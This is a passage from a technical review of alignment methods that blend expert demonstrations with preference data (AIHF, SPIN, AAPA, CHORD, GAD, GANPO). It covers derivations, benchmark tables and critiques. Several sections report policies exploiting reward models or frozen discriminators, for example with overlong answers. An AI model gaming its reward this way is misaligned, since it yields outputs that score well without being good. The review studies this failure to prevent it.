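This step would correct the petrol error from earlier sections. At $\beta = 0.1$, the mistaken reward makes the policy recommend petrol almost every time, while no expert does. If each answer has its own adjustable reward, the gradient for petrol is about −10, and its reward keeps falling until petrol becomes rare. A KL or χ² penalty would leave the mistaken reward unchanged. The same step would lower the reward of an excellent stain remover that no expert had mentioned, unless comparisons supported it.

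The relation to GAIL becomes clear if $\beta$ times the demonstration term is written, up to a constant, as

$$\min_\pi\;\Big\{\mathbb E_{\text{demo}}[r] - \mathbb E_\pi[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)\Big\}.$$

The reward model is trained to maximise this quantity and the policy to minimise it, so the training is adversarial. Unlike GAIL's discriminator, the reward does not become flat by the end of training and still ranks answers, because the policy stays near the experts only if the reward keeps pulling it away from $\pi_0$.

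Solving for the best policy after every change in the reward would be far too slow. Li and colleagues alternate instead:

1. Improve the policy for the current reward with a limited amount of RL, such as PPO.
2. Draw a demonstration, an answer from the improved policy and a labelled comparison.
3. Move the reward model along the sum of the comparison gradient and $w$ times the demonstration gradient.

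With suitable step sizes, the average squared gradient after $K$ rounds provably shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$, and so does the gap between the current policy and the best one for the current reward. The proof assumes that step 1 applies an exact formula to every state and action, which PPO on a language model does not do. It also guarantees only a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, which may not be the best reward model.

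### Adding two estimates or pooling the data

A case with two answers shows how joint training differs from the usual sequence of SFT, reward modelling and RL. Suppose experts wrote answer 1 in $n_1$ demonstrations and answer 2 in $n_2$, and annotators preferred answer 1 in $m_1$ comparisons and answer 2 in $m_2$. Li and colleagues assume that one probability $p$ governs both, so that experts write answer 1 as often as annotators prefer it. They also take $\pi_0$ to be uniform. The likelihood of all the data is then

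$$p^{\,n_1+m_1}\,(1-p)^{\,n_2+m_2}, \qquad\text{which is highest at}\qquad p_{\text{joint}} = \frac{n_1+m_1}{n_1+n_2+m_1+m_2}.$$

Joint training averages the two sources in proportion to their size. In the sequential method, SFT learns odds of $n_1/n_2$, the reward model learns odds of $m_1/m_2$, and RL multiplies them:

$$\frac{p_{\text{seq}}}{1-p_{\text{seq}}} = \frac{n_1}{n_2}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_2}.$$

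Multiplying odds adds their logarithms, so the sequential policy follows the sum of two separately estimated rewards, regardless of the size of each dataset.

Suppose two answers are equally good, 100 demonstrations split 50–50 between them, and ten comparisons happen to favour answer 1 by 6–4. The sequential policy gives answer 1 60% of the time, because the small sample of comparisons has its full effect. The joint policy gives it 56/110, or 50.9%, of the time. Over repeated samples of this size, the standard error is roughly 17 percentage points for the sequential method and 5 for the joint one.

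With the sizes reversed, so that ten demonstrations split 6–4 and 100 comparisons split evenly, the two results are again 60% and 50.9%. The joint method's advantage in this second case depends on $\pi_0$ being uniform. If $\pi_0$ is instead an SFT model fitted to the same ten demonstrations, as is natural for a language model, a policy at 60% fits both terms perfectly, so the joint method also stays at 60%.

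Using equally good answers as the example also hides a difference in aims. Suppose that, with unlimited data, 80% of experts give answer 1 and 80% of annotators prefer it. Joint training produces a model that gives answer 1 80% of the time. Sequential training multiplies the experts' odds of 4 to 1 by the annotators' odds of 4 to 1, which raises the share to 94%. That is an error if the goal is to reproduce a population's choices, but a developer who wants the model to give the better answer more often might welcome it.

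Pooling causes problems when experts and annotators disagree. In the wine example, experts recommend home treatment and the dry cleaner equally often, but annotators prefer home treatment 62% of the time. Leaving hot water aside, if there are 1,000 demonstrations split evenly between these two answers and 100 comparisons of them, joint training gives home treatment 51.1% of the time. The annotators' preference almost disappears because the demonstrations far outnumber the comparisons, and the method treats their even split as evidence that the answers are equally good. A smaller $w$ would preserve the preference, but $w$ would then have to reflect how far the developer trusts each source, which the number of examples doesn't determine.

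For more than two answers, the joint solution satisfies

$$p_i = \frac{n_i + \sum_{j\ne i} m_{i\succ j}}{N + \sum_{j\ne i} M_{ij}/(p_i+p_j)},$$

where $N$ is the number of demonstrations, $m_{i\succ j}$ counts the comparisons that answer $i$ won against $j$, and $M_{ij}$ counts all comparisons between them. Li and colleagues again call this a weighted average of the separate estimates. That is exact for two answers but only approximate for more, because the denominators in the separate and joint solutions depend on different probabilities.

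Another simulation tests what happens when demonstrations miss some answers. Of 50 answers with nearly equal rewards, the simulated experts never give the last five, while comparisons cover all 50. SFT gives those five answers zero probability, and RL with a KL penalty can't raise it, but joint training can. The simulation favours joint training by providing 200 comparisons for each of 1,225 pairs, or about 120 for every demonstration. A real SFT model also rarely gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, so SFT followed by RL would fail less completely.

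### RLHF, DPO and self-play as special cases

When $w = 0$, the reward is learned from preferences alone, and the two levels separate into ordinary reward modelling followed by RL. The demonstrations then affect the policy only through $\pi_0$, as in InstructGPT.

DPO's substitution also works for AIHF. When whole answers count as single actions, any policy that gives every answer some probability is optimal for some reward, so the policy can replace the reward in both terms. The resulting method, which Li and colleagues call Direct AIHF, minimises the DPO loss plus $w$ times the SFT loss on demonstrations. It is the same as RPO with the expert as the baseline policy and $\eta = w/\beta$. With unlimited model capacity, Direct AIHF and AIHF have the same solution. Any advantage of AIHF must therefore come from how training proceeds, either through a separate reward network that generalises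 differently or through the fresh answers that the policy generates.

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, needs no human comparisons. As *NeMo-Aligner* (2024) describes it, a frozen copy of the model answers each prompt in the demonstration set. Training then applies the DPO loss, with the expert's answer as preferred, the copy's answer as rejected, and the copy itself as the reference. After each round, the trained model becomes the new frozen copy. In AIHF's terms, SPIN uses only the demonstration data and trains the reward to rank the expert's answer above the model's own. A second variant, Self-Play AIHF, adds the usual comparison loss.

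SPIN resembles SFT more than its loss suggests. At the start of a round, every pair has a weight of one half, and the push away from the model's own answers averages to zero because probabilities must sum to one. The average gradient is then exactly $\beta/2$ times SFT's. The methods diverge later in the round, as training puts less weight on pairs that the policy already separates well. Once the model reproduces the experts' behaviour, SPIN stops changing it, so SPIN does not train the model to exceed them.

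Chen and colleagues reported that the first round of SPIN, which used 50,000 self-generated answers, performed about as well on standard benchmarks as DPO with 62,000 new comparisons, and that the second round beat DPO on most of those benchmarks. Li and colleagues found that SPIN scored higher than DPO on a one-billion-parameter model but averaged nearly three points lower on a seven-billion-parameter model.

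### What the AIHF experiments found

The smaller experiments trained Pythia models of 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. A separate reward model scored the results. The larger experiment started from a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model and used about 61,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback and 208,000 demonstration dialogues from UltraChat. The final column of its results below is an average over six tests of knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and mathematics.

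| Method | Pythia-1B score, 5,000 comparisons | Pythia-1B score, 10,000 comparisons | Mistral-7B benchmark average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.46 | 0.47 | 63.19 |
| SPIN | 0.63 | 0.63 | 60.35 |
| RLHF | 0.71 | 0.90 | – |
| Direct AIHF | 0.75 | 0.80 | 64.29 |
| Self-Play AIHF | 0.64 | 0.67 | 64.50 |
| AIHF | 1.17 | 1.19 | 64.75 |

On Pythia-1B, AIHF's lead is much larger than the reported variation between runs. Halving the number of comparisons lowered RLHF's score by 0.19 points and AIHF's by only 0.02, which fits the claim that demonstrations can make up for scarce comparisons. AIHF also stayed closer to the SFT model in KL than RLHF did, despite its higher reward. Li and colleagues attribute this closeness to the demonstrations, which shaped both the SFT model and AIHF's reward. But the 10,000 demonstrations were the preferred answers from Anthropic's comparisons, so the experiment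 tests how to use good model outputs rather than how to learn from an expert.

The seven-billion-parameter results are less convincing. AIHF beat its simpler variants by less than half a point. The paper's RLHF baseline is the released Zephyr-7b-beta, which averaged 61.68%, but that model's developers had trained it with DPO, so there is no comparison with RLHF at this size. AIHF did not use PPO either, because of hardware limits. Its policy step instead ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring of several newly generated answers.

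The weight on demonstrations raises another doubt. Pooling by amount of data would set $w$ at 208,000 divided by 61,000, or 3.4, but Direct AIHF did best with the smallest weight tried, 0.0001, and its average fell as $w$ rose to 0.01. Yet DPO, which is Direct AIHF with $w = 0$, scored a point lower. Either a tiny amount of imitation helps a great deal, or other differences between the runs explain the gap.

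On RewardBench, a test for reward models, AIHF's reward model picked the better of two answers 72.6% of the time. A reward model trained only on comparisons scored 71.2%. The whole gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 69% to 77%. Accuracy barely changed on safety questions and fell slightly in both chat categories.

The results were clearer on three simulated walking and running robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The researchers trained an expert on the true reward, took demonstrations from its best stage of training, and built comparisons from its weak and middling stages. RLHF started from a clone of the expert and failed to improve on it. AIHF started from a random policy and did better than both RLHF and a version of DPO for sequences of actions. In the hopping task, the demonstrations averaged about 3,560 points, while the better behaviour in each comparison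 averaged only 3,025. A reward learned from comparisons alone therefore had to extrapolate to behaviour as good as the expert's, whereas AIHF's reward model was trained directly on the expert's demonstrations as well.

A test on film reviews supports the proposed mechanism. With 1,000 demonstrations and 1,000 comparisons, the scores AIHF's reward model gave to its own policy's reviews had a spread close to that of the true reward, while RLHF's reward model matched the true scores poorly. RLHF fits its reward model once, before training the policy, whereas AIHF retrains it on the policy's latest answers. AIHF also reached a higher true reward at almost every level of KL divergence from the reference, though it sometimes scored poorly early in training.

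### Whether experts and annotators share a reward

In the robot and film-review tests, the same true reward was used to produce the expert and decide the comparisons, so AIHF's central assumption that demonstrations and preferences reflect one reward was guaranteed to hold. With people, this assumption can fail in several ways.

Demonstrators may be unable to perform the behaviour they want. In his thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) notes that people rarely give robots near-optimal demonstrations, because remote control is awkward and a robot arm has many joints to coordinate. Comparisons avoid this difficulty, but each one carries little information. DemPref suits such data because it learns from demonstrations first, so later comparisons can override a poor demonstration. In AIHF, comparisons can also outweigh a poor demonstration, but only if $w$ is small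 enough or there are enough comparisons.

The reward model may also learn to recognise the expert instead of good answers. Sun and van der Schaar warn that when a human or a stronger model writes the demonstrations, differences in wording and format can dominate what the reward model learns. If every expert in the wine example began with "Certainly", a reward model could separate their answers from the policy's by that word alone. AIHF partly corrects this, because the policy would soon learn to begin with "Certainly" too, and the word would no longer distinguish the two. A reward model trained only once, on a fixed set of answers, doesn't get this correction.

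That defence works only if the policy produces the answers that the current reward scores highly. The gradient formula requires answers from the best policy for the current reward, but AIHF uses whatever policy a short run of RL has produced. If the reward model overrates petrol but the policy never suggests it, no demonstration step will lower petrol's score. The error then remains until a stronger optimiser, or a later developer who reuses the reward model, finds it.

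### Learning the reward from demonstrations alone

Two of AIHF's developers later dropped the comparisons in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The method keeps AIHF's two levels and its demonstration term. The reward step pairs each expert answer with one from the current policy and minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, always treating the expert answer as preferred. SPIN builds its pairs in the same way but has no separate reward model.

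If every step were exact, this loop would undo its own progress. Once the policy matched the experts, the two sides of a pair would be indistinguishable, so the best reward would be constant, and a constant reward would return the next policy to the reference. In practice, the steps are partial. In the dialogue experiment, Zeng and colleagues ran two rounds, each continuing from the previous policy.

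They also bound the error from having $N$ demonstrations in place of the expert. If rewards lie between 0 and $C_r$, and the reference gives every answer a log-probability of at least $C_p$, the estimated objective is within

$$(C_r - C_p)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

of the true one with probability at least $1-\delta$. For long answers, $C_p$ can be −200 or lower. With $C_r = 10$ and 10,000 demonstrations, the 95% bound is then 2.9 nats. The result also applies to a reward model fixed in advance, whereas training chooses one to fit those same demonstrations.

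A one-billion-parameter model was trained to summarise forum posts using 10,000 summaries from a model almost seven times its size. The method raised its win rate against the larger model from 24% after SFT to 33%. It used no preference labels, but the larger model had been trained on human preferences, so the demonstrations indirectly reflected those preferences.

On UltraChat, with the same Mistral model as before, the average grade on MT-Bench rose from 5.37 to 6.60 in two rounds. SPIN reached 6.16 and then fell to 3.29. Chen and colleagues had reported steady gains for SPIN, which suggests that it is sensitive to its settings. The learned reward model's overall accuracy on RewardBench rose from 56% to 70%, but its accuracy on the safety questions fell from 62% to 49%, about what guessing would achieve. AIHF's reward model, which also learned from comparisons, scored 64% on those questions.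 These demonstrations evidently taught the reward model something about good reasoning and conversation, but not how to tell safe answers from unsafe ones.

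## AAPA: scoring each answer against the expert's answer

Adversarially Anchored Preference Alignment (AAPA) uses an already trained, frozen model to compare each answer the policy generates with the expert's answer to the same prompt. The policy receives a small bonus when the two are close. AIHF and its successors instead train a reward model to separate expert answers from the policy's. Qian and colleagues, who stated the constrained problem in the form given in the first section, posted AAPA in September 2025 as UniAPL and later revised it under its present name.

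According to the AAPA paper, the usual sequence of SFT followed by RL causes two failures. The first is brittle imitation. SFT trains the model only on the expert's text, so what the model learned becomes unreliable once its own answers drift from that text. The second is exploration without grounding. RL uses the policy's answers and their rewards but not the demonstrations, so the policy may waste samples on hopeless attempts, forget what SFT taught it, or drift towards answers that exploit the reward.

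### The anchor term

Let $y_E$ be the expert's answer to prompt $x$ and $y$ the policy's. A discriminator $D$ gives the pair a score between −1 and 1, and AAPA adds the loss

$$\mathcal L_{\text{ADV}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[D(x, y_E, y)\big],$$

with a small weight $\lambda$, to whatever training is under way. During SFT this gives A-SFT, and during GRPO it gives A-GRPO, which also keeps a KL penalty towards a reference policy. A single-stage version draws demonstrations and RL prompts in the same batch and minimises

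$$\alpha\,\big(\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\mathcal L_{\text{ADV}}\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\big(\mathcal L_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\mathcal L_{\text{ADV}}\big).$$

Qian and colleagues motivate this by describing SFT as reward maximisation in which only the demonstrated answer is rewarded. A policy that samples its own answers would almost never receive that reward, because it would have to reproduce a long answer word for word. A graded score gives partial credit to answers that are close to the demonstrated one.

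### POLAR as the discriminator

The discriminator is POLAR, a reward model that needs a reference answer to compare against. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, trained it in two stages. In the first stage, many different language models answer the same prompts. POLAR sees two answers $A_1$ and $A_2$ from one model and an answer $B$ from another, and minimises

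$$-\log\sigma\big(r(A_1, A_2) - r(A_1, B)\big).$$

POLAR first learns, without human labels, to score a pair of answers higher when both come from the same model. In the second stage, people rank three answers from best to worst. The best one becomes the reference, and POLAR learns to score the second above the third. Its final scores therefore reflect both an answer's resemblance to the reference and its quality.

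Dou and colleagues report that the seven-billion-parameter version of POLAR picked the preferred answer 81.0% of the time on science and technology questions, compared with 54.8% for the best earlier reward models. In creative writing, the figures were 85.5% and 57.9%. POLAR has the advantage of seeing a reference answer, which ordinary reward models don't see.

AAPA converts POLAR's score $r$ into a number between −1 and 1:

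$$p = \sigma(r), \qquad D = 1 - 8\,(p - 0.5)^2 = 8p(1-p) - 1.$$

This coefficient is highest when $r = 0$ and falls towards −1 in both directions. Qian and colleagues treat $p$ as a similarity, but a high similarity would then give a low coefficient. POLAR's training also gives zero no special meaning, since its loss depends only on differences between scores. Whether the formula rewards resemblance therefore depends on where POLAR's scores for close matches happen to fall.

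Example scores on *POLAR 7B*, the model's download page, allow a check. The last column below applies AAPA's formula to them.

| Candidate answer | POLAR score | AAPA coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of China: copy of the reference | −0.57 | 0.85 |
| Letters in "strawberry": copy of the reference | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Summary of *Dune*: copy of the reference | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| "Strawberry": right count, reworded reasoning | −2.01 | −0.16 |
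| "Strawberry": right count, no reasoning | −6.71 | −0.990 |
| "Strawberry": wrong count, no reasoning | −10.82 | −0.9998 |
| *Dune*: good summary in different words | −6.92 | −0.992 |
| *Dune*: near-copy with an invented plot | −7.71 | −0.996 |

POLAR does score exact copies near zero, so on these examples the formula rewards answers that almost repeat the expert's. It hardly distinguishes between the other answers. POLAR separates the right and wrong counts of the letter r by 4.1 points, and the formula shrinks that gap to 0.01. An answer that POLAR scored at +3 would get −0.64, the same as one at −3, although none of the published examples scores that high. Qian and colleagues don't report which size of POLAR they used, and another size might score copies differently.

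A second version of the discriminator uses the dataset's reference answer. POLAR scores the teacher's answer and the policy's answer against that reference, and the difference between the two scores replaces $r$ in the formula. If the teacher had written the good *Dune* summary in the table and the policy had written the one with the invented plot, the coefficient would be 0.72. Two answers can get the same score even if they differ from the reference in quite different ways.

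### CHORD: imitation and RL in one loss

AAPA's single-stage experiments build on CHORD, a method that Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, developed at Alibaba. Its loss is a weighted sum,

$$\mathcal L = (1-\mu)\,\mathcal L_{\text{GRPO}} + \mu\,\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}.$$

SFT followed by RL is the special case in which $\mu$ starts at 1 and then jumps to 0. CHORD lowers $\mu$ gradually. Its GRPO term has no KL penalty, so the demonstrations are the only explicit restraint on the policy.

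The gradual change is motivated by an experiment in which a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with a very different style. Accuracy on a mathematics test fell as the new style disrupted the old one, then rose above its starting point before slipping as the model overfitted. A developer who runs SFT as a separate stage therefore has to stop it at the right moment. Lowering $\mu$ over time helped, but the reward still dipped early in training, and the model picked up DeepSeek-R1's wordiness as well as its methods.

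CHORD therefore also weights each token of the demonstration by $p_t(1-p_t)$, where $p_t$ is the policy's current probability for that token. The weight is 0.25 for a token with probability 0.5 and about 0.01 for tokens with probability 0.01 or 0.99. Zhang and colleagues had first tried using no weights, which quickly made the policy's outputs much more random. They had also tried weighting by $p_t$ alone, which made the policy overconfident because it kept reinforcing what it already did.

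With these weights, the imitation loss no longer limits the forward KL from the expert as the plain SFT loss does. A token's contribution to the loss shrinks to zero as its probability does, so the loss can be low even if the policy would never produce the expert's answer. The policy can still learn from demonstrations to which it already assigns enough probability.

A-CHORD adds $\lambda\mathcal L_{\text{ADV}}$ to this loss and changes nothing else.

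### Results on Qwen3

Qian and colleagues trained two models from Alibaba's open Qwen3 family, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and used the family's 235-billion-parameter model as the expert. They took about 155,000 prompts from three instruction-following datasets. Each prompt has a program that checks the answer, for example for required keywords, and the RL reward is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. Although AAPA's theory refers to comparative preferences, the only human comparisons in the main experiments are the rankings that went into POLAR.

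The table gives the average of two instruction-following tests, IFEval and MultiIF, and the average of all twelve tests, which also cover general knowledge, coding, mathematics and Chinese.

| Training | Instructions, 0.6B | All tests, 0.6B | Instructions, 4B | All tests, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.62 | 40.81 | 80.10 | 62.52 |
| SFT | 59.97 | 38.48 | 80.60 | 60.80 |
| GRPO | 74.09 | 40.93 | 86.90 | 68.11 |
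| SFT, then GRPO | 77.40 | 42.56 | 89.75 | 65.75 |
| A-GRPO | 79.58 | 41.99 | 88.17 | 68.39 |
| SFT, then A-GRPO | 79.57 | 43.61 | 90.45 | 66.10 |
| A-SFT, then A-GRPO | 79.86 | 43.31 | 90.65 | 67.93 |
| CHORD | 73.52 | 41.19 | 86.97 | 69.30 |
| A-CHORD | 75.25 | 42.09 | 88.27 | 69.27 |

(For SFT followed by A-GRPO at 4B, the main results print an overall average of 68.11, but the twelve individual scores average 66.10.)

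The full two-stage method's headline gains are 5.77 points for the small model and 3.75 for the larger one, both measured against GRPO alone, which uses no expert answers. The gains over SFT followed by GRPO, which uses the same expert answers and reward, are 2.46 and 0.90 points. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a single score near 83% has a standard error of about 1.6 points from sampling alone. The small model's gain is probably real, since an anchor helped in every pairing at that size, but the larger model's gain could be chance.

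At 0.6B, A-GRPO without any SFT did better on instructions than SFT followed by GRPO, so at that size the expert's answers helped more as an anchor than as examples to imitate. At 4B the order reversed. Adding the anchor to the SFT stage as well made almost no difference at either size.

According to the abstract, the 4B model matches a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. It comes close on IFEval, with 82.99 against 84.29, but scores 76.73 against 85.79 on MultiIF, which has several turns of conversation. The 4B model beats its teacher's instruction-following average of 89.18, but so does the same model after SFT and GRPO with no anchor, which suggests that most of the improvement comes from the checking programs.

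The effect on other abilities is mixed. For the small model, GRPO lowered the score on MBPP, a programming test, from 23.8 to 0.4, and SFT followed by GRPO ended at 6.0. Using the anchor in both stages raised the score to 27.8, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 61.2 before training to 42.9. SFT followed by GRPO kept it at 62.0. This fall is hard to see in the main results table, which gives the fully anchored model a mathematics average of 43.72, although the three individual scores average 34.47. Two more runs at this size with other random seeds scored 39.5 and 44.0 on GSM8K, so the fall was probably not due to chance.

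The anchor improved CHORD's instruction-following by 1.73 and 1.30 points at the two model sizes and left the larger model's overall average unchanged. At 0.6B, CHORD and A-CHORD have identical results on seven of the twelve tests, probably because of a copying error. Qian and colleagues present single-stage training as the fullest expression of their idea, but single-stage A-CHORD scored lower on instruction-following than plain SFT followed by GRPO at both sizes. On competition mathematics with a Qwen2.5 model, the anchor raised CHORD's average from 24.25 to 24.64.

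With an eight-billion-parameter model, A-GRPO scored 89.65 on IFEval, compared with 87.62 for GRPO. It scored two points higher on coding but five points lower on mathematics.

### What the controls show about the anchor

Much of the anchor's benefit on instruction following may come from matching the expert's answers in length rather than in meaning. On the 4B model, Qian and colleagues replaced POLAR with two anchors that look only at the length of the answer. These scored 88.17 and 89.65 on IFEval, compared with 88.54 for POLAR and 87.06 for GRPO with no anchor. POLAR kept an advantage in coding and general knowledge, but the better length anchor was ahead in mathematics. In another test, a general text-similarity model, BGE-M3, did as well as POLAR on IFEval, with 78.93 against 78.74.

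The weight $\lambda$ also matters less than one would expect of a multiplier on a constraint. With the 0.6B base model and the datasets' reference answers, instruction-following was 76.3 without the anchor, 77.8 at $\lambda = 0.00001$, 79.0 at 0.001 and 77.4 at 0.01. Within the range the paper recommends, 0.0001 to 0.01, a hundredfold change in $\lambda$ moved the score by a point and a half. But at 0.1 training went wrong, and GSM8K fell from 63 to 27.

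The damage at 0.1 may be partly because the published loss has no baseline. Most answers get a coefficient close to −1, so the term pushes down the probability of nearly every answer the policy samples. These pushes would cancel over infinitely many samples, but with a handful of answers per prompt they leave noise that grows with $\lambda$.

The results also depend on how the score enters training. Adding POLAR's raw score to the pass-or-fail reward lowered instruction-following to 68.5. Adding the transformed coefficient to the reward gave 73.1, and using a separate loss term gave 78.9. Part of the reason is that GRPO subtracts the average reward of the answers sampled for a prompt and divides by their standard deviation. If all eight answers pass the check, their rewards differ only in the discriminator's scores, and the division scales those differences up to a standard size, however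 small they were. A separate loss term isn't rescaled this way, so it keeps the weight the developer gave it.

The KL penalty can still be needed even with the anchor. In the version that compares the policy's answer directly with the teacher's, removing the penalty raised the instruction-following score from 77.2 to 80.7 and the mathematics score from 38.8 to 41.9. In the version that goes through the dataset's reference answer, removing it raised instruction-following by about as much, but mathematics fell from 41.98 to 12.64, with GSM8K at 7.2.

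A published training example shows how little the reward depends on correct mathematics. The prompt asks how many books a library worker had in his cart, and requires a palindrome, certain keywords, two paragraphs and six bracketed placeholders. The dataset's reference answer adds four books that it should have subtracted and leaves the total as a placeholder, but it counts as correct because it passes the formatting checks. The teacher's answer gives the right total, 51.

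### A constraint or another reward

AAPA's theory calls for a limit on the policy's divergence from the expert. A fixed discriminator that compares pairs of answers imposes something else. Averaged over the expert's possible answers, its score for a given $y$ is just a number,

$$\bar D(x,y) = \mathbb E_{y_E\sim\pi_E}\big[D(x, y_E, y)\big],$$

and the policy's expected bonus is the average of that number over its own answers. This is an ordinary reward. The policy that maximises it always gives the answer with the highest $\bar D$, whereas a divergence is smallest when the policy reproduces the expert's whole distribution.

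In the wine example, suppose the discriminator gives 1 when the two answers recommend the same treatment and −1 when they don't. Experts recommend home treatment 45% of the time, so a policy that always recommends it matches them 45% of the time and gets an average bonus of −0.10. A perfect imitator, which gives the three answers in the experts' proportions, matches them only 41.5% of the time and averages −0.17. The bonus is therefore higher for a policy that never recommends the dry cleaner than for one that reproduces the experts' proportions.

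The bonus is also bounded. It differs by at most $2\lambda$ between two answers, or 0.02 at the top of the recommended range, while GRPO's standardised rewards typically differ by one or more. If a reward model overrates the petrol answer, the bonus can offset only a small part of the gain. A KL penalty has no upper bound, since it keeps growing as the answer gets rarer under the reference.

The one experiment with a learned reward supports this. Qian and colleagues replaced the checking programs with a 20-billion-parameter reward model, InternLM2-20B-Reward, which scored the 0.6B model's answers. The reward rose throughout, but the average over the twelve tests fell. Without the anchor, it dropped from 40.81 before training to 27.14 a third of the way through the data and 4.54 after two thirds. With the anchor, it was 26.90 and 6.44 at the same points. They say the anchor mitigates the damage,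 and instruction-following did end at 19.6 instead of 16.7, but either model would be useless. This was the only test with an imperfect reward learned from preferences, which is the situation the constrained problem is meant for, and the anchor did not prevent the collapse.

There is direct evidence that AAPA's policy stays closer to the teacher than GRPO's does. Its answer lengths follow the teacher's more closely, and on 500 sampled answers its log-probabilities differed less from the teacher's. These measurements are useful, but they describe where the policy ended up under a reliable reward, and nothing in the method would have stopped it from moving further from the teacher.

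### Training the discriminator alongside the policy

A discriminator that keeps learning can supply the missing divergence. Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), which Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, introduced at Microsoft, trains a student model to imitate a proprietary teacher whose probabilities nobody outside the company can see. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an added scoring layer. It learns from pairs, each with a teacher answer and a student answer, by minimising

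$$-\log\sigma\big(D(x,y_E) - D(x,y)\big),$$

and the student maximises $D(x,y)$ with GRPO. The two take turns. *AAPA* calls its own loss adversarial, but only a scheme like GAD's has an adversary.

Given two answers $u$ and $v$, one from each source, the odds that $u$ is the expert's are $\pi_E(u)\pi(v)$ to $\pi_E(v)\pi(u)$. The best discriminator reproduces these odds, which makes its score

$$D^*(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_E(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

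The average of this over the policy's answers is the constant minus the reverse KL from the expert. Sun and van der Schaar's classifier estimates the same quantity. Maximising it moves the policy towards the expert's full distribution, provided that the discriminator stays accurate as the policy changes.

The guarantee no longer holds if the discriminator stops learning. Suppose the policy gives home treatment, the dry cleaner and hot water with probabilities 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02, while experts give them with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The best discriminator scores them −0.29, 0.17 and 1.61, with hot water highest because the policy underuses it most. If a developer freezes these scores and trains the policy to maximise them, it will eventually recommend hot water every time. A discriminator that kept learning would lower the score of hot water as it became more common, and would stop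 rewarding it once its share reached 10%.

Ye and colleagues saw a version of this. They trained a student on the teacher's answers, froze the student, and trained a discriminator on its outputs. They then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the discriminator with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, very unlike the teacher's. When the discriminator kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. The frozen discriminator was the student's only reward, while AAPA's discriminator has a tiny weight and a maximum score, so the policy has much less to gain from the same exploit.

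The main experiments used 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, and compared GAD with plain SFT on the teacher's answers. GPT-4o scored the results, giving the teacher 51.7. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model went from 50.0 to 50.6 with SFT and to 52.1 with GAD. The 7-billion-parameter model went from 48.7 to 49.2 with SFT and to 50.8 with GAD. On prompts from three other datasets, SFT often gave no gain or a small loss, while GAD improved every model. Human judges preferred GAD's answers more than half the time in almost all comparisons. The SFT student shared more short phrases with the teacher but scored lower, which suggests that copying the teacher's surface patterns is different from matching its quality. The length anchors also hint at this.

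GAD depends on a warm-up before the game begins, in which the student spends one pass through the data on SFT while the discriminator learns from the same data. *SODA* (2026), which describes a later distillation method, also lists this warm-up among GAD's requirements. When the researchers skipped the student's warm-up, the seven-billion-parameter model's score fell from 50.8 to 49.7, probably because the discriminator could tell the two sources apart too easily to give useful feedback. Without the discriminator's warm-up, the score fell to 49.0, below plain SFT. Replacing the pairwise loss with an ordinary classification loss removed most of the gain in the three-billion-parameter model.

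The reported stability may also be overstated. For each run, the researchers chose the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose answers had an acceptable length. This could have hidden some drift in length, the same problem that appeared with the frozen discriminator.

GAD's only reward comes from its discriminator, so it trains the model to match the teacher, not to improve on it. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2024) had earlier applied the same kind of game to preference learning. It updates the language model and the reward model in turn, so the reward model adapts to the policy's changing answers without new human labels, and it reports gains in helpfulness and harmlessness over existing methods. A developer could also add GAD's discriminator score to a preference reward. With a well-trained discriminator, this would penalise the reverse KL from the expert itself,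 the quantity in AAPA's own statement of the problem. It would also require training a second large model and keeping the two in balance throughout the run.

### Comparing internal representations

GANPO, the method of *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026), compares models' last hidden states, the vectors from which a model computes its next word. It runs both answers in each preference pair through the policy and a frozen reference model. One discriminator learns to distinguish the policy's vectors from the reference's on preferred answers, and another does so on rejected answers. Each discriminator scores a vector relative to a running average of its scores. The policy then minimises DPO or a similar loss plus a weighted penalty for producing vectors distinguishable from the reference's.

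GANPO's discriminators keep learning, as GAD's does, but they pull the policy towards the reference model, whereas AAPA and GAD use the expert as the target. GANPO therefore inherits the reference model's mistakes, just as a KL penalty does. It also needs access to the target's hidden states, so the target can't be a proprietary expert. Hidden states may carry more information than the probability of a string, since answers with similar meanings often have similar vectors. But GANPO compares the two models only on recorded answers, so if none of those mentions petrol, neither discriminator receives the policy's hidden states for an answer that does.

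## Robot control: when the cloned expert is a bad reference

A robot's policy $\pi(a|s)$ chooses an action $a$, such as a set of joint torques, in a state $s$ that describes the robot and its surroundings. Each action affects the next state, so a policy in training soon reaches states that appear in no demonstration. A KL penalty towards a clone of the expert still applies in those states, and its effect depends on the clone's predictions outside its training data.

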